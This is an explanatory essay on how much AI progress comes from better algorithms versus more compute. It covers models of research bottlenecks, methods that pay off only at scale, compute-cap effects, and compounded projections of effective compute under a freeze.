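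In an online discussion of the study, one reader argued that a permanent ban on training runs above the current size would at most double the time until advanced AI, because researchers find better methods through many small experiments, which the ban would still allow. The reader expected an even shorter delay for hard tasks, where algorithms seem to account for a larger share of the gains.

In *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* (2023), John Wentworth argued that algorithmic progress had overtaken compute growth. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that the compute of the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, far faster than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown later found for algorithmic efficiency. But compute growth soon slowed. Wentworth put AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of 2017, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs and GPT-4, six years later, at only 10 to 20 times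 as much, a doubling every 17 to 22 months. A newer estimate for the largest models gave a compute doubling time of 10 months, slightly longer than Erdil and Besiroglu's nine months for algorithms. Wentworth had only a rough impression of algorithmic progress in language models. He thought that the Chinchilla rule alone was worth at least a factor of four, and that better prompting and fine-tuning had added more.

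Doublings from compute and algorithms add up, so each one's share of growth in effective compute follows from its doubling time. If compute doubles every 10 months and algorithmic efficiency every nine, effective compute doubles about 2.5 times a year, and algorithms supply 53% of that. Without growth in compute, any given gain would take 1.9 times as long. With the older figures of 3.4 months for compute and 16 for algorithms, algorithms supply only 18%, and the same gain would take 5.7 times as long. With the 4.1-fold yearly compute growth that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, and nine months for algorithms, the share is 40%. The "half" attributed to algorithms therefore depends on which years and models set the compute trend.

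One commenter objected that the Chinchilla correction was a one-time boost, and another replied that every algorithmic improvement is a one-time boost. The reply is correct, but it means that forecasters need a reason to expect a steady supply of new improvements.

### What happens to the search for methods

Critics in both discussions replied that these shares come from an accounting exercise. The ImageNet studies compare methods that already exist and count the FLOPs in each final training run. Even if faster chips helped researchers discover a method, the comparison still attributes the whole gain to the algorithm. One commenter on Wentworth's essay concluded that the share attributed to compute is a loose lower bound on compute's real contribution.

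The same commenter proposed a thought experiment in which hardware stops improving in 2011, when Nvidia's GTX 590, with 3 gigabytes of memory, was new. If the freeze only halved the speed of progress, researchers in 2023 would be six years behind, and a decade later they would have to train GPT-4 on 2011 cards. At 30% of its rated speed, a GTX 580 from the same period would need about 670,000 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOPs, roughly GPT-4's training compute. The commenter expected researchers in that world to waste their effort on small hand-made adjustments, or to publish good ideas with tests too small to convince anyone.

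The CIFAR-10 results don't show whether progress would continue if compute stopped growing. Hardware from 2011 was fast enough to run Jordan's 94% recipe, but nobody knows whether researchers would have found the recipe without the machines that came later.

The reader who had proposed the halving replied that under a ban on large runs, chips would keep getting cheaper and small experiments would continue. The two sides were partly discussing different policies. A cap on the size of training runs would still allow experimental compute to grow, whereas a halt in chip production or a heavy tax on all AI hardware would restrict experiments too.

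### A model with researchers and experimental compute

The effect of a general freeze depends on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe algorithmic progress with the equation

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

A is algorithmic efficiency, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or automated. The constant θ sets the overall speed. If φ is below 1, improvements get harder to find as methods get better. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. F combines the two inputs into research effort:

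F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The weight γ sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and careful thought can replace many experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of experiments limits research however many researchers there are. When σ is exactly 1, F becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

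The table below gives both inputs equal weight and sets research effort at 1 before the freeze. Compute then stays fixed while the number of researchers grows.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Near 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 |

If compute had grown along with the researchers, effort would have risen 10-fold and 100-fold in every row.

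The same equations can be used to predict what happens if compute stops growing. Suppose that training compute, experimental compute and the number of researchers had all been growing at the same rate, that algorithms supplied half of progress, and that φ is below 1. All compute then stops growing, but the number of researchers keeps growing. If the inputs are substitutes, algorithms eventually improve as fast as before, and total progress runs at half its old speed. If σ is exactly 1, algorithms improve half as fast, and total progress falls to a quarter of its old speed. If the inputs are complements, research effort hits a ceiling and progress slows towards zero. A freeze on all compute would therefore only halve the speed of progress if the inputs are substitutes and the number of researchers keeps growing.

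Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When chips get cheaper relative to salaries, a firm that can easily substitute compute for employees should buy much more compute per employee. Measuring compute in FLOPs, they estimated σ at 2.58. But a FLOP may not be the right unit, because testing an idea near the size of the largest models takes more compute every year. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, their estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make experiments and researchers strict complements.

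The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every firm and year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. That estimate also fits the freeze argument poorly, because if the largest models stop growing, the compute needed for each experiment at their size stops growing too, and a fixed stock of compute would support as many of them each year as before.

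Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take a stronger position and treat experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic research. In their model, algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of compute in the long run, so halving that growth would halve all progress and stopping it would end progress. They applied the model to METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they forecast that agents would handle month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the forecast delay was seven years.

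The paper tests its model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that the time horizon rises steadily with training compute within each. This supports only the link between training compute and capability. The paper still assumes that compute drives the discovery of algorithms, and an appendix shows how adding human labour would weaken the result.

### Methods that pay only at scale

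Even a cap that spared small experiments would slow progress if the best methods work only in large training runs. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson and colleagues call a method compute-dependent if it gives little benefit, or does harm, with little compute but helps greatly with a lot, and compute-independent if it helps about equally in both cases. They tested several techniques on two sizes of a GPT-2-style model and measured each one's compute-equivalent gain over the plain model.

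| Technique | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two rows improve with size, as expected of compute-dependent methods, but neither reaches 1. The experiment therefore shows that these methods hurt at small scale, but not that they help at large scale. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Short training may explain part of that drop, because each run lasted 50,000 steps and the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge.

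Multi-query attention is an unusual example because it mainly saves compute after training. When a transformer generates text, each of its attention heads stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set, so the chip reads far less from memory. Noam Shazeer introduced the method in 2019 and found that it cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds but left training time almost unchanged. The saving matters more as models get larger and texts get longer. The method would be rejected in a contest scored on training time, but its rejection wouldn't show that progress in training efficiency requires scale.

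DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, can support either side. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are slower than H100s because of US export rules. Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality, took 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s. Sanderson and colleagues see this 11-fold reduction as evidence that better methods can continue to raise performance when hardware is scarce. But 2.8 million chip-hours is equivalent to running 2,000 chips for 58 days, and the figure excludes earlier experiments. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) adds that DeepSeek's most important techniques, such as mixture of experts, work best at scale. Josephson, who worked on the same experiments as Sanderson, guesses that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative efficiency gain.

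The comparison of LSTMs and transformers gives stronger evidence of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the inventions of 2012 to 2023 improved efficiency about 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets but only about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOPs. If budgets had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, efficiency would have grown 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.1-fold, even if every invention had still arrived on schedule. That is 37% of the measured rate on a logarithmic scale. The 3,360-fold estimate relies on a long extrapolation, so the percentage could be quite different.

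Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute would also delay discoveries, because researchers have little reason to pursue a method that seems to help only modestly in a small test. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The transformer, their main example of a scale-dependent method, took little compute to develop. Barnett (2025) estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that the experiments in the original transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, on a single machine with eight chips. That is as much compute as five or six runs of Karpathy's 2024 NanoGPT baseline.

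Barnett made similar estimates for 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A quarter of them needed almost no FLOPs, because they perform the same arithmetic more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model, though some of these needed a large cluster for testing. A regulatory cap limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

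These figures come from published experiments, so they exclude the compute spent on failed ideas and on most later tests at larger scale. That excluded compute may be very large. Prime Intellect's two-week search, which lowered the NanoGPT optimizer record by 2%, used roughly 2 × 10²² FLOPs, about 500 times Barnett's figure for the transformer. But researchers under a compute cap would probably stop unpromising runs earlier and choose smaller tests.

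Barnett also found that the compute used to develop a typical innovation had grown about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOPs by 2028. It's unclear whether new ideas need that much compute or researchers just use what they have.

Tom Davidson of Forethought has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few laboratories can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that the experiments now called small have themselves grown. A test on several hundred H100s is small compared with the training of GPT-4 but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. If compute stopped growing for everyone, these experiments would stop growing too.

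Automated researchers might get more from each experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a researcher who can learn as much from an experiment one-thousandth the size can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But extrapolating from small experiments could remove a compute bottleneck only if AI systems kept getting better at it.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI systems could improve AI software at an accelerating pace on a fixed stock of chips, partly by inventing learning algorithms that need far less data. A shortage of new data would not stop experiments, because researchers can reuse the same data in each one. However, the essay concedes that algorithmic progress might be only half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which could plausibly prevent the acceleration.

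Halving the speed can matter a lot because the outcome depends on a threshold. Suppose doubling all past research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Automated research can then speed itself up if r is above 1, but it fades if r is below 1. At half the speed, an estimate of 1.5 that ignored training compute would fall to 0.75, below the threshold. Epoch AI notes that published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1 and that none of the models behind them includes larger training runs as a source of software progress. Tadepalli, whose growth ratio of 1.07 barely exceeds a similar threshold, also leaves compute bottlenecks to later work.

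Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would accelerate without more labour or compute only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They compared this threshold with reports of how much AI tools help engineers, which suggest a gain of about 9%, though the figure has been rising. By this rough estimate, automated research could not yet make up for a freeze in compute, but it might soon.

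### Four rates for four quantities

A forecaster also has to choose a rate of algorithmic progress, and the published figures measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. Its equation for algorithmic progress is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, with a range of 1 to 50.

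Leading models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, and by about 0.3 units after removing the effect of larger training runs. The second figure is 54% of the first, a modern version of the "half", but given the uncertainty in the 0.3, the share could be anywhere from 18% to 91%. This measure of algorithmic progress also includes every gain that did not come from the compute of the final run, including gains from better data and from training models to reason at length. The causal objection applies here too, since laboratories made these improvements while their experimental compute was growing.

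In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, such as architecture and optimizer, have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 1.3-fold a year, not counting the transformer itself. The estimate also leaves out better data, longer context and hardware-specific engineering, which he treats as separate categories. Byrnes says he is far from an expert on the subject.

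Byrnes also doubts the estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about 4-fold a year, which would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its chip utilization falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. The engineers have achieved a 1.5-fold gain, but a forecaster who assumes constant utilization has already counted that gain in the growth of compute.

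Prices have fallen faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of answering a question on a science test at 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

Inference cost, the cost of using a model, can fall without any improvement in training. Multi-query attention makes text generation much cheaper but training slightly less efficient. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, also lowers prices, but somebody must first pay to train the large model. An earlier estimate had inference costs falling 3-fold a year at constant quality, and Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of that fall. In a freeze, prices could therefore keep falling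 for some time while the best available model hardly improved.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | What becomes cheaper | What the factor includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6 | Training a small model to a fixed loss | Training recipe and faster code, with the text source fixed |
| Byrnes | About 1.3 | Training a language model | Core learning algorithm only |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6 | Training a model to a given capability | Recipe, data and later stages of training |
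| Epoch AI's price study | About 13 | Running a model at a given score | Chips, distillation, serving software and profit margins |

### Five years at three rates

Small differences between yearly rates become large when compounded. The table shows how much effective compute would grow over five years at 1.6-fold a year (the speedrun), 3-fold (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) and 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess). The middle column applies Forethought's suggestion that, if training compute stayed constant, methods might improve only half as fast on a logarithmic scale.

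| Yearly algorithmic gain | Compute fixed | Compute fixed, methods improving half as fast | Compute growing 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 10 | 3.2 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 240 | 16 | 280,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 320 | 120 million |

With compute fixed, the highest rate gives 10,000 times as much effective compute as the lowest. None of the three rates was measured while compute was frozen. The 10-fold rate probably includes gains that appeared only because training runs were growing, so it is a poor guide to progress if they stopped growing. The 1.6-fold rate leaves out gains from better data, which developers could continue to collect.

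A speedrun rate is most useful for estimating how much compute it will take to repeat a known result. If a model takes 10²⁵ FLOPs to train today, 1.6-fold yearly progress implies that an equivalent one will take about 10²⁴ in five years, and any fall in chip prices would reduce the cost further. The commenter who rejected the causal reading of such trends agreed that they are useful for this, for example in judging when a system will run on ordinary hardware. The estimate is only approximate for large models, because distillation could greatly reduce the compute needed to copy one and some speedrun techniques may not transfer to them.

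Predicting when a new capability will arrive is a different problem, because nobody knows how much effective compute it will take. If it needed 1,000 times today's level and compute stayed fixed, the three rates would give 15, 6 and 3 years. If it needed 100,000 times, they would give 24, 10 and 5. The capability might also depend on a kind of training that has no value in a small model. Epoch AI suggests that learning from human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time at the size of GPT-2, although both became important in much larger models.
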